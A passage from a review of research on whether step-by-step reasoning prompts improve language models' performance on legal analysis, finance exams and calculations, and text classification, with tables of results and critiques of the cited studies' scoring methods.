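| Eight examples from earlier exams | 62 | 86 |

In 2021, IRAC got three more questions right than a plain true-or-false prompt, which got 58. In 2022, IRAC got five fewer right than the generic request for steps. The six-part scheme was the best of the nine in 2021 but also fell behind the generic request in 2022, as often happens when researchers pick a winner on a small test. Wording alone had effects of similar size. With a slightly older version of the model, adding the word "following" to the plain prompt raised the score from 58 to 60.

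Naming a scheme also doesn't ensure that the model reasons before it answers. In the paper's example of an IRAC reply, the model began with "False" and then gave an explanation that agreed with the statement it had rejected.

Reasoning steps helped more clearly in a test on US civil procedure, where a model must decide whether a proposed answer to a legal question is right. Lu and Kao (2024), in *0x.Yuan at SemEval-2024 Task 5*, used the open model Mixtral-8x7B. Its accuracy was 55% with direct answering, 58% with a chain of thought and 63% with IRAC, and its F1 scores were 0.49, 0.53 and 0.60 respectively. But the IRAC method called the model twice, first to write the analysis and then to judge the answer using it, so the second call may account for some of its lead. Three other legal schemes scored almost the same as IRAC, and Lu and Kao found that the analyses were very similar.

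The example used to show IRAC's advantage is weak evidence of better legal reasoning. The proposed answer, that a federal court should apply Kentucky law, is marked wrong in the dataset. With IRAC, the model also marked it wrong, but explained that the court would apply Kentucky law.

### Contracts and precedents

Vaddi (2026), in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, compared direct answering with written steps on three legal datasets. The nine models were mostly small, and all of them came out between 2023 and 2025. Their average accuracies were:

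| Task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Three examples with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI: does a clause support a statement, contradict it or not mention it? | 57.0% | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| CaseHOLD: which of five holdings (legal rulings) fits a citation missing from a court opinion? | 53.7% | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| ECtHR: which articles of the European human rights convention did a state violate? | 4.9% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

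This looks like the expected pattern, since the contract task supplies the text that decides the answer, while choosing a holding depends more on familiarity with precedents. The contract result is also relevant to LegalBench, a widely used collection of 162 legal tasks. According to *Thomson* (2026), 14 of those tasks come from ContractNLI, and 118 involve interpreting contracts, statutes or other legal language.

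However, the scoring may have exaggerated the loss on CaseHOLD. When a reply contained several valid labels, the scoring program could take the first as the answer. The same flaw created a false loss in the MMLU experiment described earlier. Vaddi also limited chains to 512 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong.

The gain on contracts is also uncertain. Only two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron-9B, averaged higher across the three datasets when asked to reason in steps. Both had done unusually badly when answering directly, at 35.8% and 11.1%, so asking for steps may have made up for a poor baseline.

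Two other recent legal tests gave every model the same structured prompt, so their results can be used to rank the models but don't show what the structure added. *LAR-ECHR* (Chlapanis, Galanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) asked models to pick the next argument in a human rights case, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers Colombian statutes and case law.

### Three prompts for insider-trading cases

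Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, compared ways of guiding a longer legal analysis. They collected 1,389 Chinese insider-trading documents from the securities regulator, the national prosecutor's office and the supreme court. Each model read a description of the case and analysed the parties' liability under three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked for a full chain of reasoning and a conclusion.
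- The expert prompt added a fixed path, from how the inside information arose, through who knew of it, the trades and the illegal gains, to the applicable law and the penalty.
- The self-devised prompt told the model to construct its own path and then follow it.

Since even the plain prompt asked for reasoning, the study compares different kinds of steps and has no direct answering to compare them with.

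Legal experts had recorded the elements of each decision, with help from a language model, in an average of 43 fields per case. One measure, which the study calls IRAC recall, is the share of these fields that the model's analysis matched. The other is a grade from a DeepSeek model acting as judge, with 1 point for an A, half a point for a B and none for a C. The results for ten of the 19 models, as percentages, were:

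| Model | Recall, plain | Recall, expert path | Grade, plain | Grade, expert path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 61.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| Lawyer-LLM (trained on law) | 45.9 | 52.6 | 27.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3 | 58.1 | 68.5 | 57.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 63.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
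| o1-mini (reasoning) | 72.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |

The expert path improved both measures for all four legal models and for five of the eight general ones, but it lowered the grades of five of the seven reasoning models. The judge may have favoured analyses by other DeepSeek models, but that can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's grade fell by 32 points when only the prompt changed. The grading instructions rewarded coverage of the six stages on the expert path, which should have raised grades under the expert prompt.

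The prompt that let models devise their own path did better than the expert prompt on both measures. The paths varied but consistently covered seven core legal elements, so the experts' list probably added little to what the models already covered without it.

One case suggests how a fixed path can go wrong. An official bought 83,700 shares in December 2007, a week before the news became public. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 applied the 2005 securities law, then in force, and got an A. With the expert path, it cited the 2019 version, invented part of the argument about when the official learned the news, and got a C. The expert path did lead the model to address the illegal gains, which the plain analysis had left out, but without share prices, the model could give only a formula.

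Neither measure shows whether a model reached the correct verdict. Recall gives credit for matching details such as the trader's gender and year of birth, so a sound argument can score lower for leaving them out. An analysis could match most of the fields and still get liability wrong. Legal experts agreed with 88% of the judge's grades in a sample of 380, but each grade combines the conclusion with coverage and clarity. A law firm that needs correct verdicts would have to score the verdicts separately.

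### Calculations from company reports

Written steps should work well for questions about company accounts, because the answer follows from figures in the text. If a report gives operating income of $418 million for one year and $452 million for the next, the growth rate is (452 − 418) / 418, or about 8.1%. FinQA is a well-known dataset of numerical questions about financial data, and ConvFinQA and TAT-QA also test financial question answering.

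Having the model write a program is probably a good choice for this kind of calculation, because amounts in company accounts are usually large. Programs clearly beat chains of thought on the large-number school problems that Sprague and colleagues tested. But this evidence is indirect, because those problems stated the relevant figures in a few sentences, while a company report may contain hundreds of figures.

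The model still has to choose the right figures. If it divides by the second year's income instead of the first, the program runs without error and returns a plausible 7.5%. Units cause similar mistakes. When an interest rate rises from 4.25% to 4.50%, the increase is 25 basis points, 0.25 percentage points or about 5.9% of the original rate, and an interpreter will compute any of these correctly. An analyst can check the figures against the report if the model returns the row, year and unit of each one along with the program.

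### Professional exams in finance

Finance exam questions often combine a calculation with a rule the model has to know. One Chinese question describes a company that had only five directors on 25 April 2015, although its articles require nine. The correct answer is that the company must hold a shareholders' meeting within two months. Working out the date is easy, but written steps won't help a model that doesn't know how many vacancies require a meeting or how long the company has to call it.

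The question comes from *CFinBench* (2024), for which Nie, Yan and colleagues collected 99,100 questions, mainly from mock exams. They compared direct answering with written steps for three models, using only questions with more than one correct option:

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Direct answering, three examples | Chain of thought, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.81% | 47.95% | 47.39% | 47.62% |
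| Qwen-14B | 36.51% | 27.65% | 40.66% | 29.96% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 37.27% | 29.48% | 37.58% | 31.11% |

Chain-of-thought prompting made no real difference to GPT-4, while the smaller models lost about 8 to 9 points when the prompt included no examples. The scoring rule may have contributed to the losses. A model got partial credit for naming some of the correct options but nothing if it included a wrong one, so a model whose reasoning led it to add one wrong option lost all the credit. These are old models, and the comparison does not separate calculation questions from pure recall questions.

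A year later, *FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams for investment professionals. It compared the question alone with three other prompts: a generic request for steps, a request to put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags, and the same tags with nine "blueprints". Each blueprint is a text flowchart for approaching one area of finance, such as bonds or derivatives.

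| Model | Question alone | Generic steps | Tagged steps | Tags and blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 69.7% | 75.7% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 88.2% | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
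| Fin-R1 (finance) | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DianJin-R1 (finance) | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Fin-o1 (finance) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

Generic steps helped seven of the nine models. The two that lost points, DianJin-R1 and Fin-o1, had already been trained to reason about finance. Gemma gained 25 points, so large an increase that its score when given only the question probably understates its ability. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by almost 14 points, more than any of the prompts did, and the prompts added almost nothing once thinking was on.

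Nitarach and colleagues report that their method helped most in quantitative areas, which fits the expectation that reasoning steps help more with calculation than with knowledge. But the kind of question can't be the whole explanation. CFinBench and the CFA questions are both professional exams, yet reasoning steps lowered small models' scores on CFinBench and usually raised them on the CFA questions. The models, answer format and scoring rule also differed.

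### What an expert's procedure adds

*FinCoT* reports as its main result that blueprints raised the untuned Qwen3-8B's score from 63.2% to 80.5%. Tags with no financial content raised it to 78.5%, so the blueprints added only 2 points. They beat both other step prompts on only three of the nine models.

Another test makes it doubtful that the financial content produced even those 2 points. Nitarach and colleagues gave the untuned Qwen3-8B a single blueprint for questions on every topic. It scored 79.3% with the economics blueprint and 78.9% with the one for bonds. Its scores with the nine blueprints ranged from 78.9% to 80.7%, so the choice of blueprint hardly mattered. The blueprints did shorten this model's replies, to about 380 tokens on average from 3,420 with tags alone. An AI research tool gathered the material for them, and people with financial training reviewed it, which took about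 two hours per area. Blueprints based on an analyst's own experience might contain more that a model doesn't already know.

Legal schemes have a similar limit. *LEGO* (2026) argues that IRAC guides the procedure but does not capture how several legal rules interact with one another and the facts. In *LawThinker* (2026), a system that looked up the law and checked each step did 24% better than models that reasoned from memory and 11% better than systems with a fixed workflow. When a model lacks the relevant rule, retrieving it is likely to help more than prescribing the order of the analysis.

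A fixed procedure can make a model perform worse if the model already has a good method, as happened with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on the insider-trading cases. Ability alone doesn't predict this, since GPT-4o gained from the same procedure and o3-mini gained slightly. A practical test is to compare the expert's procedure with a generic request for steps and with a request for the model to plan its own, using cases with known outcomes. Comparing it only with the question alone would credit the expert's procedure with gains that any request for steps might bring.

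Giving the model the expert's knowledge as points to check, in any order, may also work better. For the insider-trading cases, the most useful instruction might have been to apply the law in force on the date of the trade. The six-stage path didn't include that instruction, and DeepSeek-R1 got that point wrong.

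## Sorting texts into categories

Sorting a clinic's messages into routine and urgent usually requires no calculation. The model reads "my repeat prescription runs out on Friday" and predicts which label the clinic would use. Because there are no intermediate results to record, written reasoning steps mostly restate the message.

Classification tasks tend to have few labels, so a model can gain or lose many points just by favouring one of them. The correct label is also often a matter of convention. *Codebook LLMs* (2024), on measurement in political science, points out that researchers can define "protest" in several ways, so the right label for an article depends on which definition they use. A careful chain of thought can therefore reach a defensible label that the annotators did not choose.

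### Seven methods on five datasets

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared seven prompting methods on five sets of short texts:

- AG News, news articles on four topics
- TREC-QC, questions sorted by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number
- SST-2, sentences from film reviews, positive or negative
- SemEval-2018, tweets that are ironic or not
- iSarcasmEval, tweets that their own authors labelled as sarcastic or not

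The main tests used no worked examples. Besides the methods already described, they included "bagging of cues", which collects several separate clues and combines the judgements based on them, and a long chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens. The other methods had a limit of 512 tokens per call, and the temperature was 0.9 throughout. These are the macro-F1 scores of the five large models, out of 100 and averaged here over the five datasets:

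| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Vote | Tree | Graph | Cues | Long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 81.9 |

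Guo and colleagues describe the gains from step-by-step reasoning and voting on large models as typically 1% to 3%, but the average gains are 0.5 points for a single chain of reasoning and 1.0 for a vote. All of the single-chain gain comes from DeepSeek, and the other four models lost 0.3 points on average. Step-by-step reasoning added about 1 point on the news, question-type and sarcasm tasks, and slightly lowered scores on film reviews and irony.

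Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as direct answering. With GPT-5.2, a vote used 13 times as many tokens and gained 0.4 points, while the long chain used under four times as many and gained 1.7 points. However, the long chain lowered the averages of Gemini and Qwen3-Max.

Small models produced much larger swings in both directions:

| Model and task | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Vote | Tree |
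|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, news topics | 82.75 | 86.73 | 86.55 | 47.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, irony | 44.02 | 66.07 | 75.11 | 78.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sarcasm | 62.14 | 52.21 | 55.13 | 50.57 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more useful for subjective tasks such as detecting irony, because it brings out implied meaning. That would explain Qwen's gain of almost 35 points, but not why Llama lost 10 points on the closely related task of detecting sarcasm.

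### A preference for one label

Label bias could explain both results. *Beyond Performance* (2024) defines it as a model's tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the text. If prompting for steps weakens or strengthens this tendency, the score can change a lot even if the model is no better at interpreting the texts.

Some of the direct scores are so low that the most likely cause is bias toward one label. Random guessing would get about half of a two-label test right, but Gemma-3-4B scored only 28.55% on the sarcasm test in both accuracy and macro-F1. A model would get almost exactly these scores if one tweet in seven were sarcastic and it labelled all of those correctly, but also labelled five in six of the other tweets sarcastic. In that case, always answering "not sarcastic" would have been right 86% of the time.

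On the same assumption of one sarcastic tweet in seven, the published accuracy and macro-F1 scores imply roughly these error rates for two other models:

| Model and method | Sarcastic tweets caught | Ordinary tweets called sarcastic | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct answering | 99% | 79% | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, tree | 63% | 17% | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct answering | 48% | 18% | 62.1 |
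| Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | 96% | 50% | 52.2 |

The tree made Qwen much less likely to answer "sarcastic", which raised its score because most tweets are ordinary. It also made the model miss over a third of the sarcastic ones. Written steps made Llama more likely to answer "sarcastic". It caught twice as many sarcastic tweets, but its score fell because the false alarms lowered it by more than the extra catches raised it. These figures give little reason to think that either model got better or worse at recognising sarcasm.

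A clinic that must not miss an urgent message might well prefer the kind of change that lowered Llama's score. By contrast, *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), on detecting unsafe or invented content, reports that reasoning improves accuracy but can lower the share of cases caught at the settings that matter most in practice.

Researchers can measure label bias directly. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) gives the model random words from the same kind of text, which have no correct label, and records which labels it tends to choose. Correcting for this bias raised macro-F1 by up to 37% on the most affected tasks, without any written reasoning steps. A cruder check is to count how often the model gives each label under each prompt and compare this with the true shares. If the clinic's new prompt raises macro-F1 and halves the number of messages labelled urgent, changing the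 definition or applying a simple correction might do the same with far fewer tokens.

### Why the tree may have collapsed

Label bias is less likely to explain GPT-4o-mini's fall to 48 on news topics. Sorting news by topic needs little tree search, but a useless search should still score about the same as direct answering, not 35 points lower. The same method scored 87.2 with GPT-5.2 and 84.8 with Gemini, so the problem is probably how the weaker models handled this setup. A branch may have hit the 512-token limit before it reached a label, or the high temperature may have produced poor branches that the model then rated highly.

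In one example, the tree moved a report headed "Indian state rolls out wireless broadband" from science and technology to world news. This is an error under the dataset's labels, though a newspaper could print the report in either section.

There are other reasons to be cautious about small differences in these results. GPT-5.2's direct answers on film reviews were 94.53% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 95.26. With two labels, macro-F1 can't exceed accuracy if every reply contains a valid label, so the scoring program must have failed to find one in some replies.

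The number of runs is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues report five runs per setting, but an average over five runs of the 500 questions in TREC-QC has to be a multiple of 0.04%. GPT-4o-mini's scores of 86.27% for direct answering and 54.90% for the tree are not multiples of 0.04%. The first would fit three runs and the second two. Many of the scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini show no variation, which suggests a single run, since the temperature was 0.9. The number of models is unclear too, because the abstract gives ten but the paper lists and reports nine.

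### Sentiment in financial news

Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested the classification of 4,845 sentences from financial news, a specialised task with well-documented human labels. Five to eight people with knowledge of finance judged whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative for the share price in the short term, and the majority judgement became the label. Nobody checked the labels against actual prices.

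They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3-mini four prompts. One asked for only the label, two asked for short or long reasoning before it, and the fourth asked for the label first and then an explanation. The table compares sentences on which all annotators agreed with those on which only 50% to 65% did:

| Model | Annotators who agreed | Direct answering | Short steps | Long steps | Label first |
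|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 89.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50–65% | 56.1 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 89.0 | 77.6 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50–65% | 55.2 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 79.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 82.5 |
| o3-mini | 50–65% | 50.4 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 54.2 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did best when answering directly. The largest loss was on the clearest sentences, where short steps lowered GPT-4.1's score by more than 11 points.

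The label-first results suggest that reasoning did not cause all of this loss. When GPT-4.1 gives the label first, its explanation comes too late to affect the label, yet its score on the clearest sentences still fell by 6 points. Roughly half of the loss could come from the wording of the prompt. o3-mini did better with the label first, but it reasons internally before it writes anything, so the prompt changes only the order of its visible reply.

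GPT-4.1's errors show another shift between labels. About 28% of the sentences were positive, but the model labelled 39% positive when answering directly and 47% after short steps. Most of the additional errors were neutral sentences labelled positive. The annotators also found these two labels the hardest to separate, because companies describe routine events in cheerful language. For example, o3-mini treated a company's presence in a few American towns as a sign of growth, while the annotators labelled the sentence neutral.

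Sometimes a model's reasoning was sound but its label was still marked wrong. Annotators generally called even a 1% rise in sales positive, but models that reasoned at length sometimes treated such a small rise as unimportant, as an investor might. The test measures agreement with the annotators, so a bank that wanted an economic judgement would need different labels.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that longer replies scored lower and took this as a sign of overthinking, but difficult sentences may simply lead to longer replies.

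Other work on sentiment and emotion found little benefit for larger models. *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* (Zheng, Zhao and Li, 2025) tested reviews that express mixed feelings. With one example in the prompt, reasoning steps raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 24% to 62% on one set, but they had minimal effect on larger models. However, a weighted vote among the tested models determined the correct answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with the larger models. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) studied labels for emotion and morality and found that larger models' answers stayed close to their prior expectations even when the prompt contained examples of reasoning.

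### Labelling changes to code

Programmers often label each change to their code as, for example, a new feature, a fix or a documentation change. Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026), in *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, had three open models assign one of six such labels to 3,200 changes from a database project. The accuracies were:

| Model | Definitions only | With labelled examples | With written steps |
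|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.6% | 61.5% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 56.5% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Average | 43.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |

Al Hasan and colleagues conclude that labelled examples work best and that steps do not add to the gain. But nearly all of the average gain comes from Mistral, which seems to have given almost every change the same label when the prompt included examples. A model that always gives the same label, and is correct for 61.5% of the texts, has a precision weighted by category size of 0.615 × 0.615, or about 0.38. Mistral's was 0.382, and its weighted F1 also fits this pattern.

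This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the dataset is approximately balanced, since always giving one of six equally common labels would be right only 17% of the time. Macro-F1 would have made the problem visible, because a model that always gave the most common label would score only about 13 out of 100. For the other two models, examples raised scores by about 1 point, while steps lowered Llama's score by 7 points and DeepSeek's by 1.5. The study is therefore stronger evidence that steps didn't help than that examples did.

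### Categories with written rules

Step-by-step reasoning should help more when a label depends on explicit criteria that the model can check one at a time. Classifying political events is a good test. One widely used codebook classes an activist's announcement of a hunger strike as a threat, the strike itself as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 1,033 reports to sort into 15 such categories. The average macro-F1 scores were:

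| Contents of the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Category names | 45.7 |
| Labelled examples without full definitions | 49.0 |
| Names and short definitions | 57.4 |
| Definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 63.3 |
| The same, with a request for steps | 47.7 |

Asking the model to reason in steps removed nearly all of the gain from the detailed rules. On a subset of 312 reports, though, it raised accuracy from 61.9% to 64.2%. The steps may therefore have lowered performance mostly in rare categories, which affect macro-F1 more than accuracy.

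Steps helped more clearly when He and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1". F1, weighted by category size, was 51.9 with the detailed rules alone and 62.5 with steps added. A model that can't rely on a familiar word has to match the text to a definition, and written steps may help it do so. The prompts still contained some of the original names, so the test didn't fully exclude their influence.

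Results in content moderation are mixed. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that judges content under whatever policy the prompt contains. Its slow mode, which reasons first, was 74.2% accurate, against 72.0% for its fast mode. The gain was larger, from 68.0% to 72.2%, when the policy allowed something that the model would normally call unsafe. But in *GMP* (2026), another test with explicit moderation rules, turning on DeepSeek-V3.1's thinking mode lowered macro-F1 from 57 to 47. The paper suggests that reasoning led the model away from the literal rules.

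Screening research papers for a review is perhaps the closest match to the clinic's needs, since reviewers work from written criteria. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) cites a study in which optimised prompts that made the model work through the criteria were more accurate than zero-shot prompts, and better at both finding relevant papers and rejecting irrelevant ones. Optimising the prompts may have contributed as much to these gains as working through the criteria did.

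*The Promise and Challenges of Using LLMs to Accelerate the Screening Process* (2024) better separates the effect of examples from that of reasoning steps. Compared with a basic zero-shot prompt, several examples without steps raised the odds of a correct decision by 33%, a single example without steps by 43%, and several examples with steps by 46%. A single example without steps therefore did almost as well as several examples with them. None of these studies shows a large gain over a fair baseline, so a clinic with written criteria has reason to test steps but not to rely on them.

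A small gain can still be worth the cost when there are few texts to categorise. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), a reasoning model agreed with human raters slightly better than its non-reasoning counterpart, by 0.043 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. It cost about eight times as much, but annotating all 64 transcripts cost only 0.66 yuan.

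### Definitions, examples or a trained classifier

Written definitions are the simplest alternative to reasoning steps. In the event-coding test, short definitions added almost 12 points and detailed rules another 6. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts and found that including the review's selection criteria raised F1 by about 8 points. But definitions do not make a model fully reliable. When He and colleagues listed the same detailed rules in reverse order, 21% of the predictions changed, although accuracy stayed about the same.

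Labelled examples can help as much as steps, and the two can work together. Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B with four examples in the prompt:

| Task | Direct answering | Direct answering, four examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 78.3 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Question types | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.0 | 85.9 |
| Film reviews | 92.9 | 93.8 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
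| Irony | 44.0 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Sarcasm | 32.0 | 42.3 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

Direct answering with examples worked best on news and film reviews. The large gains on irony and sarcasm may again come partly from correcting a bias towards one label. GPT-5.2 gained only about 1 point from examples when answering directly.

Examples work better when they resemble the text being classified. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the labelled examples closest to each text. With Mistral-7B, random examples lowered weighted F1, while the closest ones raised it from 54.8 to 77.4 on reports of political violence and from 40.4 to 55.1 on sentences from party manifestos.

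Taking the most common label among the same examples, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain on the violence reports and 75% on the manifestos. An organisation with thousands of labelled texts should therefore try this before paying for written steps. Mishra and colleagues drew on nearly 21,000 labelled reports and 5,700 labelled sentences, far more than most clinics will have.

Another option is a small classifier trained on labelled texts, which needs little computing power to run. Vamvourellis and Mehta tested FinBERT-Tone, which was trained on 10,000 sentences from analysts' reports. On news sentences on which annotators fully agreed, it scored 89.7, level with GPT-4o's direct answers, but on the most disputed sentences it scored 43.6 against GPT-4o's 56.1. It also misclassified phrases such as "smaller loss" as bad news. A related model scored 96.2 on the sentences with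 full agreement, but it had been trained on much of the test set.

Fine-tuning can also suit tasks where the rules vary. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes classifiers trained on a varied set of policies the researchers generated, so that users can supply their own. The 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o-mini without writing any reasoning steps, and training it to reason improved the results further.

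The main risk with examples and trained classifiers is that they preserve old decisions. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of categories in the prompt and found that Mistral's answers matched the original meanings more often than the new ones, although on two of the three datasets most answers matched neither. Fine-tuning on the old labels made answers match the original meanings more often. If the clinic decides that a lost inhaler now counts as urgent, changing the definition in the prompt may have little effect while the stored examples are still labelled routine. When some definitions were swapped in a test on the violence reports, Mistral scored 37.0 with the old labels on the examples and 73.9 with labels that matched the new definitions.
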